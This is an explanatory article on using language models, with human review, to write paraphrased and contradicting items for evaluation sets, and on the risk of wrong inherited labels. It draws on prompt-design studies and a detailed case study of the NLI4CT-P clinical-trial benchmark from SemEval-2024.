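# Using language models with human review to write paraphrases and contradictions for evaluation sets, and the risk of wrong labels

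## What are paraphrased and contradicted test items for?

An evaluation set, or benchmark, is a fixed collection of test items with answers that researchers use to score language models. Since 2023, builders of these sets have increasingly had ChatGPT-style models write some of the items. The model rewrites an existing item to either keep or change its meaning, and people then correct or discard the results.

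Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *SemEval-2024 Task 2*, give an example from NLI4CT-P, their evaluation set about clinical trials. Slightly shortened, one original item and two of its rewrites are:

- The protocol lasts 14 days.
- The protocol lasts two weeks.
- The protocol lasts three hours.

A model gets the trial report along with one of these sentences and has to decide whether the report makes the sentence true. Suppose the report describes a 14-day treatment. The correct answers are then yes, yes and no. If the model sees only the first sentence and answers yes, almost nothing follows about how it got there. All four models in this table would earn full marks on the original item:

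| Answers to "14 days", "two weeks", "three hours" | A likely explanation |
|---|---|
| yes, yes, no | The model worked out the duration |
| yes, no, no | The model matched the string "14 days" |
| yes, yes, yes | The model says yes to most statements |
| yes, no, yes | The model guessed |

Luck still plays a part, but a smaller one, because random guessing gets the first sentence right half the time and all three right one time in eight.

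The premise is the text that the model takes as given (here the trial report), and the statement, which older papers call the hypothesis, is the claim it judges. The relation between them is entailment if the premise makes the statement true, contradiction if it makes the statement false, and neutral if it does neither. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) gives an example of how a small change to the statement can change the relation. The premise describes a woman washing dishes at the edge of a river. The statement that she washes dishes in the river counts as entailment, but adding that she is camping makes the pair neutral, because the premise does not establish whether she is. NLI4CT-P uses only entailment and contradiction. An item's label is the answer that the evaluation set treats as correct.

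The "two weeks" sentence is a meaning-preserving rewrite, or paraphrase, and the "three hours" sentence is a meaning-altering rewrite. A contrast set consists of an original item and small edits of it, some of which change the answer.

Jullien and colleagues compute two scores from such groups. Consistency is how often a model gives the same answer to an original and its meaning-preserving rewrite, whether or not that answer is right. Faithfulness is how often a model changes its answer when the label changes, counting only originals it answered correctly. Neither score means much alone, because on the three sentences above the model that always answers yes gets a perfect score for consistency and zero for faithfulness, while the string-matcher gets zero for consistency and a perfect score for faithfulness.

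### From hand edits to ChatGPT

The underlying idea is older than language models. Linguists use minimal pairs, words that differ in one sound and in meaning, to show that the sound matters in a language. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) applied a version of this idea to a wide range of evaluation sets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, which gave contrast sets their name. They were concerned about systematic gaps in the data. In SNLI, a well-known collection of premise–statement pairs, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" often appear in contradictions but almost never in entailment items. A model can learn this pattern and answer without reasoning. Kaushik and colleagues trained a classifier on SNLI statements with the premises removed, and it still chose the right answer out of three 69% of the time. When they trained it on statements from the original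 and edited pairs together, it did barely better than guessing.

For the contrast sets, researchers who knew the data well (usually the people who had built it) took items from ten datasets and edited them by hand, typically so that the answer changed. Most edits took one to three minutes, which comes to somewhere between 17 and 50 hours for a thousand. Scores fell everywhere. On DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, a strong model of the time went from 79.9 on the original test to 54.2 on the edited items. Gardner and colleagues also used a stricter measure, contrast consistency, which gives credit for a group only if the model gets every item in it right, the original included. There the same model managed 39.0. (This is a different quantity from the consistency score in NLI4CT-P, which ignores correctness.)

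Models may have scored lower on the edited items because those items were harder or had more mistakes. To check this, Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four of the datasets, with different people writing the edits and answering them. Human scores dropped by between 0.4 and 6.8 points, much less than the models' scores on three of the datasets and somewhat less on the other. Without a check like that, a low score on rewritten items could be due to either the model or the rewriting. Even a clean contrast set can only expose failures, and passing it doesn't prove that a model would handle edits nobody thought to write.

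Kaushik and colleagues had already tried something similar with crowd workers. They gave each worker a text and a new target label, and asked for the smallest coherent edit that would make the new label true. For the premise–statement pairs, three other workers then checked each result, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. Editing a sentence took around four minutes. Each revision cost 65 cents and each verification cost 15 cents, and the whole study cost a little under $10,800.

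Rule-based edits were the easier alternative, in which a program swaps "he" for "she" or replaces a word with a synonym. Gardner and colleagues thought automatic methods could handle some easy cases, including paraphrase, but were sceptical about edits that change the answer, since writing those would usually take a model that could already do the task. That objection was reasonable in 2020, but models that could do many of these tasks arrived soon afterwards. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, an intermediate step, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) steered a language model into rewriting whole documents with a different sentiment, allowing much looser edits than a word swap.

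In *ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification*, Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2023) reran an earlier crowdsourcing study, using ChatGPT instead of human workers to rephrase requests such as asking when a bank opens. The original study paid about five cents per paraphrase, and ChatGPT cost roughly one six-hundredth of that. ChatGPT's paraphrases were also more varied. With plain instructions, they contained 1,218 distinct words against the crowd's 946, and their sentence structures differed more from one another. However, ChatGPT never changed "NY" to "New York", a substitution that human workers make easily.

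The 1:600 ratio covers the fee for using the model but not the hours that one of the researchers spent reading every paraphrase. Writing became very cheap, but the cost of checking fell much less. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, note that a model returns its rewrites at once, so a builder can review them, revise the instructions and try again without waiting for crowd workers. Their own attempts still needed several rounds of manual review.

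### The inherited label

The saving also comes from the labels, because in most of these projects nobody answers the rewritten items from scratch. A paraphrase keeps the label of its original, and a rewrite that the builder requested as a contradiction gets the label "contradiction". The labels are right if the generator, the model that writes the rewrites, did what the prompt asked.

Suppose a language model is asked to contradict "The protocol lasts 14 days" and writes "The protocol lasts at least three hours". The first sentence makes the second true, since 14 days is longer than three hours, but this is easy to miss at a glance. The item is still labeled a contradiction, because that is what was requested. A tested model that correctly answers that the second sentence follows from the first is then marked wrong, while one that answers "contradiction" only because "14 days" and "three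 hours" don't match is marked right. The wrong label therefore rewards the shortcut that the rewritten item was meant to detect.

Label noise is the general name for items whose label is wrong or for which no single label is defensible. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) examined samples from fifteen popular evaluation sets and found both kinds. One arithmetic item mentions 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but its recorded answer is 2. Relabelling fixes that item, but nothing fixes the question "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" A worker had changed "is" to "isn't" to produce a question that the passage couldn't answer. Vendrow and colleagues removed items like it.

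A person made that edit, so careless rewriting is not unique to language models. But a generator given one flawed prompt can repeat the same mistake across hundreds of items. Only the validator, meaning the person, model or automatic rule that decides whether a rewrite is acceptable, can then keep the mistake out of the answer key.

### Why a test set is less forgiving than training data

Many machine learning researchers worry fairly little about wrong labels, and some evidence supports them when the labels are in training data. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) reports that networks trained to recognise handwritten digits still got above 90% accuracy on the test after 100 randomly labelled examples were added for every clean one. Random errors push the network in all directions and mostly cancel, while the correct labels keep pushing it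 the same way, provided there are enough of them.

More recent results are mixed for language models trained with an automatic checker that rewards correct answers. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model on short programming problems and reversed the checker's verdicts on a random share of them. With up to 20% reversed, the model scored within one percentage point of one trained without reversals, though given the uncertainty, the loss could be nearly three points. At 40%, performance dropped substantially.

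Zhu and Kang (2026) argue the opposite in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They found that at least 16% of the "incorrect" answers were correct in training data that earlier work had presented as 100% wrong. After those were removed, models trained on the wrong answers were 8–10% less accurate than models trained on clean data.

These two results conflict less than their titles do. Zhu and Kang find a loss of only 1.5% at 10% noise. The studies also handle errors differently. Plesner and colleagues redrew the errors each time the model received a problem, so a problem with a reversed verdict in one round would probably have a correct one in the next. In Zhu and Kang's study, each wrong answer stayed with its question throughout. A bad rewrite in a dataset also persists, so Plesner and colleagues' more optimistic result probably doesn't fully apply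 to it.

Wrong labels in a test set don't cancel out as they might in training. A wrong label marks a right answer wrong for every model that takes the test, and adding more items with the same error rate doesn't help. If five labels in a hundred are wrong, a perfect model scores 95. Measuring the harm from noisy training also requires a reliable test, though a test's reliability doesn't depend on the training data. Plesner and colleagues could see that noisy training had done little harm because they scored the finished models with the original, unreversed checker. This would have been much harder to see if the test had been noisy too.

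Gill and colleagues write that imperfect synthetic data may improve training but is "unacceptable for benchmarking". Taken literally, this would rule out most of the evaluation sets that the field relies on. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, on average, across ten widely used test sets. Correcting the labels in the two sets they examined most closely didn't change which models scored higher. But in one of the two, a further 6% of mislabelled images would have been enough for the worse of two image classifiers to score higher on the uncorrected test set.

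A modest amount of label noise can leave a ranking intact, but it does more damage near the top of the scale. Vendrow and colleagues describe a habit of retiring an evaluation set once models reach about 95% on it, on the assumption that the remaining errors come from flaws in the set. After cleaning the labels, they still found real model failures. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen and finds "it" full of ink, and most of the models they tested in early 2025 failed to identify whether "it" was the pen or the coffee.

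Kaushik and colleagues, Howard and colleagues, and Cegin and colleagues all produced rewrites largely as training material. Builders of evaluation sets adopted a technique developed for training data, where a few bad items do little harm.

### What agreement between reviewers can hide

Builders often cite the rate at which two reviewers agreed as evidence that their rewrites are sound. This rate can make the reviews look much more reliable than they are when nearly every rewrite passes. Suppose two reviewers each judge the same 100 rewrites, each marks 90 as valid, and they give the same verdict on 90. Their agreement rate is 90%, but they would have agreed on most of the rewrites even if each had chosen which 90 to mark valid at random.

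Cohen's kappa corrects for this. As *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* sets out, it compares the observed agreement $P_o$ with the agreement $P_e$ that chance alone would give:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement that chance would produce. $P_e$, the chance agreement, is the product of the two reviewers' rates for each verdict, added across the verdicts. Both say "valid" by chance with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both say "invalid" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so $P_e$ is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44. If each reviewer had passed half of the rewrites, chance agreement would have been 0.50, and the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

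In the example, both reviewers passed the same 85 rewrites and rejected the same 5. Each also rejected 5 that the other passed, so they agreed on a third of the 15 rewrites that at least one of them rejected. If all 15 are faulty, each reviewer working alone would have let 5 bad items into the evaluation set. If only the shared 5 are faulty, each reviewer rejected 5 good items along with the 5 bad ones.

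Kappa doesn't show which of these happened, and it tends to fall when one verdict is rare, even if the reviewers are careful. A kappa of 0.44 is therefore a reason to check the ten disputed rewrites, even though the 90% figure alone would not have prompted a check.

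## How are language models prompted to write the rewrites?

The prompt is the instruction the generator receives along with the original item. It can be a few plain sentences, or a page of rules backed by a program that makes the edit. Longer prompts usually leave the model fewer choices, but each remaining choice could lead to a wrong label.

### Plain requests

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *SPARSECL*, built a search tool that takes a passage and finds others that contradict it. They knew of only one public dataset suited to testing it, so they created more data by having GPT-4 Turbo write three paraphrases and three contradictions of each passage they took from two question-answering datasets.

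The main instruction in the contradiction prompt is "Rewrite the given paragraph to contradict the original content." The paraphrase prompt requires the same meaning with no added information. Both prompts also require the rewrite to match the original in length, style and format, and to omit any introductory words.

One of the originals describes ice hockey as a contact team sport on ice, usually in a rink, in which skaters use sticks to shoot a rubber puck into a net. GPT-4's contradiction describes it as a non-contact sport on grass, often in an open field, in which players kick a soft leather ball into a goal, which is roughly a description of football. The contradiction changes at least five facts at once: the level of contact, the surface, the venue, the use of sticks and the puck.

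The label is safe, since nobody could think both passages true. But the item is a weak test, because a model that notices any one of the five changes gets it right. The hand-made contrast sets used small edits so that a wrong answer would point to a particular weakness, and nothing in this prompt asks for a small edit. (It would have suited Xu and colleagues too, since their search method assumes that contradicting passages differ in a few respects and agree in the rest.)

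The paraphrase prompt forbids adding information but not dropping it, and GPT-4's paraphrase of the hockey passage leaves out that the players skate. That omission hardly matters, but a paraphrase of a trial report could leave out a dose or an "at least" under the same prompt. Xu and colleagues checked their data by "random inspection" but give no numbers for it.

They noticed that GPT-4's passages were easy to tell from human writing, even though the prompts asked for text as close as possible to the original in style. They therefore removed the human originals from the collection, so that a model couldn't use the difference as a shortcut. If an evaluation set mixes human originals with model-written contradictions, a tested model could do well on it by treating machine-sounding text as false.

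### Temperature and repeated outputs

Xu and colleagues set the temperature to 1 and took three outputs per prompt. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each candidate token $i$ a score $z_i$ and then picks at random, with probabilities that depend on the temperature $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose only two words are likely to come next, and at $T = 1$ the more likely one has a probability of 80%. Lowering $T$ to 0.5 raises that to about 94%, and raising it to 2 lowers it to about 67%. When $T$ is close to zero, the model picks the most likely word every time, so three requests return practically the same paraphrase.

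A temperature of 1 gives some variety, but only by chance. The three outputs may differ in a couple of synonyms, and the model sometimes picks an unlikely word with the wrong meaning.

### Asking for variety

Another way to get varied rewrites is to ask for several in a single response, so the model can make each version different from the ones before it. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write ten versions of each multiple-choice question this way to find out how much a model's answers depend on the wording.

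The prompt requires GPT-4 to keep the meaning the same but lets it change almost everything else, for example by using slang, typos, all capitals, a hypothetical framing or irrelevant context such as a biography. GPT-4 may combine at most two styles in one version and must tag each version with the styles it used. The suggested tags include "exaggeration", "metaphorical" and "reversed_role", which sound like styles that could change the meaning.

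A question with a biography added in front of it isn't a paraphrase in the strict sense, because it contains claims that the original didn't. But an answer key only requires that the correct answer should stay the same, which Chua and colleagues verified by hand. Whether the added context is irrelevant depends on the question. If someone asks for the usual dose of a painkiller, the answer doesn't depend on whether she is a retired teacher, but it does depend on whether she is asking for her six-year-old.

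The loose definition also makes the results harder to interpret. Chua and colleagues used entropy to measure how much a model's ten answers varied, with zero meaning that all ten agreed. Seven answers of A, two of B and one of C give 1.16 bits, and GPT-3.5 averaged 1.01 bits across 600 questions. That variation may come partly from the rewording, partly from the typos and partly from the distracting context. The style tags could help separate these effects if GPT-4 tagged its own rewrites correctly.

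Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, control variety more tightly. Each request to their generator, GPT-4.1-mini, contains a single cue, which is either a structural tip, such as reordering the clauses or switching between active and passive voice, or a tone, such as polite or casual. A program then discards any version that shares 80% or more of its words with the original. This method deliberately produces different kinds of paraphrase and keeps out typos and biographies. A few of the tips are still a little risky. For example, one is to compress or expand the sentence slightly, and compressing it can easily remove a condition.

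People judged about 1,250 of the resulting pairs and agreed with the pipeline on 92–98% of them, depending on the dataset. Two automatic checks had already removed suspect paraphrases, so the prompt alone would probably do worse.

Builders can also feed earlier outputs back into the prompt. *Effects of diversity incentives on sample diversity and downstream model performance* (2024), a study of paraphrases for training data, compares three ways to do this: banning prominent words from earlier paraphrases, showing the most unusual paraphrases as hints, and using those unusual paraphrases as the next sentences to rewrite. The last method, called chaining, seems the least suitable for an evaluation set because it paraphrases paraphrases, so small shifts in meaning can add up even if each step looks fine. Chaining also produced most of GPT-4's mangled or empty outputs.

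### Splitting the task into steps

Some edits are too intricate for a single request. Gill and colleagues tried to reproduce two reading tests with GPT-4 Turbo, including CondaQA, which has questions about negation in Wikipedia passages. One type of CondaQA edit changes what the negation covers but leaves the negating words in place. Gill and colleagues began with the instructions for CondaQA's crowd workers, and at best 4 of the 16 edits they checked were valid. With a prompt written from scratch, 8 were valid.

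They then split the task into four requests within one conversation, so that each answer is available to the next step. In their human-written example of the edit type, the original sentence says that almost everything a man owned was destroyed, "with the exception of a guitar and an automobile". The negating words are "with the exception of".

1. The model identifies what the negation covers. Here, that is the destruction of the guitar and the automobile.
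2. It writes a question that has this as its answer, for instance "Which possessions survived?", with the answer "a guitar and an automobile".
3. It edits the sentence so that the question gets a different answer, while keeping the negating words. The guitar can move to the other side: nearly everything was destroyed, including a guitar, with the exception of an automobile.
4. It puts the new sentence back into the passage and repairs whatever no longer fits. If a later sentence has the owner playing that guitar, it has to change.

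The CondaQA question about this passage is whether the owner, Parsons, could use the guitar after the fire, and the answer changes from yes to no.

The third step is clever because "make this question come out differently" is concrete, unlike a linguist's instruction such as "change the scope of the negation", and a person or another model can check the result. With the question added, 12 of 16 edits were valid, up from 10 for the previous version. That difference of two passages could easily be luck, so the results are better evidence for the overall redesign than for adding the question.

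The chain also doesn't guarantee that an edit changes the answer to the evaluation question, because the question in step 2 is a different one. Suppose that in step 3 the model replaces the automobile with a motorcycle. The edit changes what the negation covers, as requested, and it changes the answer to "Which possessions survived?" But the guitar survived in both versions, so the answer to the evaluation question is still yes. A builder who assumed that every such edit reverses the answer would get this label wrong. Gill and colleagues avoided the problem by collecting new answers from people.

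### Edits that a program applies

In all of these methods the model writes out the new text itself, so it can make changes that nobody asked for. Thorat, Laban and Wu (2024) prevented this in *SummExecEdit*, an evaluation set that tests whether a model can tell that a summary misstates a document. To create summaries with deliberate errors, they had a model return the exact words to remove from a summary, the words to replace them with, and a short explanation of the error. A program then made the swap and left the rest of the summary unchanged. They call this an executable edit.

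For comparison, the three researchers also had models write out the whole summary again, changing at most five words. In both prompts, they asked for six edits at a time and ruled out easy errors such as antonyms, added negations and swapped numbers, dates or names. Two of the researchers then judged edits from three models without knowing which model and prompt had produced each one. They judged whether the edit was controlled (one precise change), whether it made the summary inconsistent with the document, and whether the error was complex (not trivial to spot). Each column in the table counts only the edits that also met the criteria in the columns to its left.

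| Model and type of edit | Controlled | Also inconsistent | Also complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, executable | 92% | 85% | 49% |
| Claude 3 Opus, free | 97% | 88% | 32% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, executable | 87% | 81% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, free | 90% | 81% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, executable | 77% | 73% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, free | 86% | 72% | 18% |

Thorat and colleagues conclude that executable edits are superior. This holds for complexity with the two stronger models, but not for correct labels. The share of edits that were both controlled and inconsistent is about the same for the two methods, and slightly lower for executable edits with Claude 3 Opus. Free edits even did better on control, although one would expect a fixed replacement to improve it.

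The reason for the gain in complexity isn't clear either. The executable prompt refers to examples of good error types, and the free prompt doesn't. Only the free prompt has the five-word limit, which might by itself push a model towards simple errors.

The second column matters most for labels. Among the edits judged controlled, between 6% and 10% of those from the two stronger models failed to make the summary inconsistent. Because the models were asked to introduce an error, a label inherited from the request would wrongly mark these summaries as inconsistent. The inconsistency judgement is fairly reproducible, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 on the 202 edits that both researchers saw. Kappa was only 0.61 for complexity, where the executable format has its advantage.

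For the full evaluation set, GPT-4 Turbo sorted the edits by type, and Thorat and colleagues removed those that changed a date or number or replaced a word with its antonym. This filter makes the set harder, but it doesn't test whether the remaining edits introduce an error.

A program can confirm that the words to be replaced occur in the original and that nothing else has changed, but not that the replacement makes the sentence false. Replacing "14 days" with "at least three hours" is a valid executable edit, but it produces the same faulty contradiction as before.

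A single replacement can also be too small. *iFlip* (2026), which has a model revise its edits repeatedly in response to feedback, found that earlier methods often changed only some mentions of a name or thing, leaving the text inconsistent. People rated the revised texts higher than those of two earlier methods, but the revisions aim to change a classifier's prediction. The prediction may change only because the classifier made a mistake, so the ratings don't show that the correct answer changed.

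### Fixed terms and fixed formats

Many prompts list what the rewrite must preserve. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) uses a strict version that requires the paraphrase to keep the same "intent, constraints, numbers, entities, and requirements" and stay in the same language. The model must also not answer the question it is rewriting, a natural mistake for a chat model. The paper still reports occasional mild drift in meaning and adds a second check.

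A prompt may list the details a rewrite must keep, but an instruction such as "keep the numbers" is ambiguous. If it means keeping the digits, the generator can't change "14 days" to "two weeks", the kind of rewrite that shows whether a model is only matching strings. If it means keeping the quantity, the generator can make that change but may convert the number incorrectly. For a clinical evaluation set, it may be safest to keep drug names and units word for word and to allow conversions only where a reviewer checks each one.

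A reworded question must still be a question. For multiple-choice items, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) rewords only the question and leaves the answer choices in their original order, so that a change in score can't come from a change in the options.

Most of these prompts also fix the output format. The strict prompt asks for exactly *k* paraphrases as a JSON array, a machine-readable list. Chua and colleagues use tags, and Faghih and colleagues ask for a single line. A fixed format lets a program count the outputs and detect missing ones. In the 2025 study, the generator refused to paraphrase 31 of 53,966 questions, typically because of explicit language. An evaluation set about violence or drug use could lose many more, and it would lose its most sensitive items first.

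### Which prompts work best?

Few studies compare prompts and have people judge the results. Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2024) come closest in *Towards Human Understanding of Paraphrase Types in Large Language Models*. They asked a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 to make one specific kind of change to a sentence, such as reordering it or replacing the adjective in "a smiling senior policeman" with the verb "smiled". The prompt contained no worked example, one example, five examples, or one example with the reasoning written out (chain-of-thought). A fifth condition used a version of the model fine-tuned on paraphrases.

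| Method | Requested change made |
|---|---|
| One example with reasoning | 69% |
| Five examples | 63% |
| No example | 61% |
| One example | 55% |
| Fine-tuned model | 50% |

Each method had 100 attempts, and one person judged each attempt, so the gap between 69% and 61% could well be chance. Prompts with one plain example did worse than prompts with none, perhaps because the model copied the example too closely. The kind of change mattered much more than the prompt, with success rates ranging from 34% for one kind to 82% for another. When people ranked the successful paraphrases, they preferred those from the five-example prompt to those written with reasoning.

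These percentages measure how often the model made the requested change, not how often the label was correct. If the model was asked to substitute a synonym but reordered the sentence instead, the paraphrase counts as a failure even though its label is correct. Only 17% of the failures changed the meaning.

Adding examples to a prompt can also make the rewrites worse. When Gill and colleagues added examples of reasoning types to their prompts for writing new questions, the number of valid questions rose from 7 to 12 out of 16 for DROP, the reading test with arithmetic, but fell from 13 to 6 for CondaQA. Samples this small are also a risky basis for choosing a prompt. Gill and colleagues' best prompt for adding a reasoning step to a DROP question produced 13 valid edits out of 16, but only 65 out of 100 on a larger sample. Choosing the prompt that scores best in several small trials partly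 selects for luck, so a builder should test that prompt again on new items.

The choice of model may matter more than the wording of the prompt. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026) uses three models to rewrite template-made questions in natural language, and includes a manual check of 50 paraphrases from each. GPT-OSS 20B kept the meaning in 96% of them, Qwen3 4B in 78%, and Gemma 3 27B, the largest of the three, in 62%. But 96% of Gemma's paraphrases were fluent, so a reviewer who checked only for awkward wording would have approved most of the faulty ones.

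## How did one clinical-trial benchmark build and score its rewrites?

NLI4CT-P, the source of the "14 days" example, is a rewritten version of an older set called NLI4CT. For NLI4CT, clinical experts wrote 2,400 statements about breast cancer trials and labelled each one as entailment or contradiction. The premises come from 1,000 reports on ClinicalTrials.gov, a US government register. Each premise is one section of a report, covering who could take part, the treatment, the results or the adverse events. Some statements are about a single trial, and others compare a "primary" trial with a "secondary" one.

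Jullien and colleagues built the new version for a competition at SemEval-2024, a workshop where research teams work on the same tasks. They rewrote the 500 test statements and the 200 development statements (which teams use for tuning) but did not change the 1,700 training statements. They kept the details of the rewriting secret until the test phase ended on 31 January 2024, so that models couldn't learn its patterns in advance.

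### Five kinds of rewrite

ChatGPT 3.5 wrote four of the five kinds of rewrite, and people then corrected its output. In the paraphrase of the 14-day statement, a "treatment plan" has "a duration of 14 days", and in the contradiction, the protocol lasts an entire year. A numerical paraphrase changes only the figure or the unit ("2 weeks"), while a numerical contradiction substitutes a conflicting figure ("3 hours").

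The fifth kind adds a definition from the US National Cancer Institute's thesaurus to an otherwise unchanged statement. In the published example, a definition of "lacks energy" comes before the statement that the protocol lasts 14 days. The definition is irrelevant, so the label stays the same.

Verma and Raithel (2024), in *DFKI-NLP at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, the paper of one of the competing teams, give the labels for each kind of rewrite in the test set:

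| Kind of item | Items | Entailment | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| Paraphrase | 1,500 | 750 | 750 |
| Appended definition | 1,500 | 750 | 750 |
| Contradiction | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Numerical paraphrase | 224 | 91 | 133 |
| Numerical contradiction | 276 | 0 | 276 |

Three rewrites of each original make 1,500. There are far fewer numerical rewrites because many statements had no number or unit to change and reviewers discarded some poor outputs. Jullien and colleagues don't say how many were lost for each reason.

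### The instructions to ChatGPT

Each of the four prompts includes three worked examples and asks for three rewrites of one statement in JSON format. The prompts for paraphrases and contradictions ask for formal, straightforward language and tell ChatGPT to keep the trial names. The two numerical prompts allow changes only to numbers and units, and require ChatGPT to convert the value if it changes the unit.

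Some of these instructions don't suit their task. The contradiction prompt requires every statement to name both the primary and the secondary trial, but nearly half of the test items concern only one trial. If ChatGPT followed the rule for those items, it would mention a trial that isn't in the premise. The published "entire year" example names only the primary trial, so either ChatGPT ignored the rule or a reviewer corrected the sentence.

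The conversion rule makes sense for numerical paraphrases, but the numerical contradiction prompt repeats it word for word. A model that correctly converts days to weeks turns "14 days" into "2 weeks", which doesn't contradict the original. In the paraphrase prompt, only the word "paraphrased" implies that the meaning has to stay the same.

ChatGPT also received only the statement, not the trial report, so it could check whether two sentences agreed but not whether its new sentence was true of the trial.

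### An undocumented review

With prompts like these, a lot depended on the people who corrected the output. Jullien and colleagues call this step "human-in-the-loop correction" and give almost no details. They don't report how many people reviewed the rewrites, whether the reviewers had clinical training, or whether two people judged the same rewrite. They also don't give an agreement rate or kappa, or say how many rewrites the reviewers corrected or rejected.

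The correction rate would have been especially useful. If reviewers had to fix 40% of the rewrites, they probably missed others that needed fixing. A rate of 2% would mean either that ChatGPT made few mistakes or that the reviewers read too quickly to catch them.

The test set contains exactly 1,500 paraphrases and 1,500 contradictions, three for every original, so reviewers must have repaired or replaced every bad one they found. Discarding a sentence is safer when it is hard to fix, but this seems to have reduced the count only for the numerical rewrites.

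### Consistency and faithfulness as formulas

Let $y_i$ be an original statement, $x_i$ a rewrite of it, and $f$ the model's answer, with 1 for entailment and 0 for contradiction. Consistency covers the $N$ pairs in which the original and the rewrite have the same label:

$$\text{Consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1 - |f(y_i) - f(x_i)|\bigr)$$

Each pair scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ. Faithfulness covers the pairs in which the labels differ and the model answered the original correctly:

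$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|f(y_i) - f(x_i)|$$

Here a pair scores 1 if the answer changes. Suppose that a report describes a 14-day protocol and two patients with a rash. An invented model correctly answers "entailment" to "The protocol lasts 14 days", but wrongly answers "contradiction" to "Two patients had a rash". Its answers to six rewrites might be:

| Rewrite | Label | Model's answer | Score |
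|---|---|---|---|
| The protocol runs for 14 days | entailment | entailment | consistency 1 |
| The protocol lasts two weeks | entailment | contradiction | consistency 0 |
| The protocol lasts a year | contradiction | contradiction | faithfulness 1 |
| The protocol lasts three hours | contradiction | entailment | faithfulness 0 |
| A rash affected two patients | entailment | contradiction | consistency 1 |
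| No patient had a rash | contradiction | contradiction | not counted |

Consistency is 2/3 and faithfulness is 1/2. The model is wrong about the rash both times but still gets a point for consistency, which is how the scoring is meant to work, according to the competition's website, NLI4CT. The last row doesn't count because the model had already answered "contradiction" to the original, so repeating that answer doesn't show that it noticed the change.

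Each pair of an original statement and its rewrite counts towards consistency if the two labels match and towards faithfulness if they differ, whatever the kind of rewrite. Jullien and colleagues label every contradiction "contradiction", even when the original statement was already false. In that case the labels match, so the pair counts towards consistency. Guimarães, Martins and Magalhães (2024) report in *Lisbon Computational Linguists at SemEval-2024 Task 2* that 82.7% of rewrites keep their original's label. The remaining rewrites, about 865 of the 5,000, count towards faithfulness and make up roughly half of all the contradictions.

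### What the competition found

Twenty-five teams described their systems in papers. The models date from early 2024 or before, so their scores don't show what current models can do. Jullien and colleagues also report F1 on the 500 originals. F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of the model's "entailment" answers that are right and recall $R$ is the share of true entailments it finds. The best F1 was 0.80, below the previous year's top score of 0.856.

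Models with similar scores on the originals scored differently on the rewrites. Gema, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Edinburgh Clinical NLP at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, used GPT-4 without extra training and got an F1 of 0.78. Another team got 0.77 with DeBERTa, a far smaller model. GPT-4's faithfulness was 0.95, the highest of all, while the DeBERTa system's was 0.67.

Several teams guessed what kind of rewrites to expect and trained their models on similar ones they had made themselves. Smilga and Alabiad (2024), in *TüDuo at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, used GPT-3.5 to write extra training examples, which raised faithfulness and consistency but tended to lower F1 on the originals. In experiments by Guimarães and colleagues, the Lisbon team, training on a mixture of hand-checked and automatic rewrites raised faithfulness from 0.72 to 0.83. Training on a set three times as large, but with only unchecked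 rewrites, gave 0.78. They suspect that the automatic rewrites' poor quality explains the lower score. Jullien and colleagues list this kind of training as a limitation, since a model trained on similar rewrites may not perform well on other kinds.

### Which rewrites caused the errors?

After the competition, the organisers released the labels and the kind of each rewrite. The Lisbon team, whose model tied for the best F1, used them to break down its errors:

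| Kind of item | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Original | 19.8% |
| Paraphrase | 22.9% |
| Numerical paraphrase | 25.9% |
| Appended definition | 40.6% |
| Contradiction | 19.5% |
| Numerical contradiction | 8.7% |

The error rate in the table is highest for the appended definitions, the only kind of rewrite that ChatGPT didn't write, so bad rewriting by ChatGPT can't explain it. Guimarães and colleagues attribute the high rate to their training data, which had no examples with added text. Jullien and colleagues treat the definitions as background truths, though a strict reader might object that the trial report doesn't support them.

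Other teams also had trouble with the definitions, which were Verma and Raithel's weakest category among the kinds of rewrite with both labels. Micluța-Câmpeanu, Creangă and colleagues (2024), in *UniBuc at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, worked around this by deleting everything except the first sentence that contained the word "trial". This improved their score but sometimes removed information the model needed.

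The Lisbon model's 8.7% error rate on numerical contradictions may not reflect skill with numbers, because every one of those items is labeled "contradiction". A model that answers "contradiction" whenever something looks off will do well on them and badly on numerical paraphrases, where the Lisbon model's error rate was three times as high. Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues saw the same pattern and concluded that their model treated almost any change of wording as a conflict.

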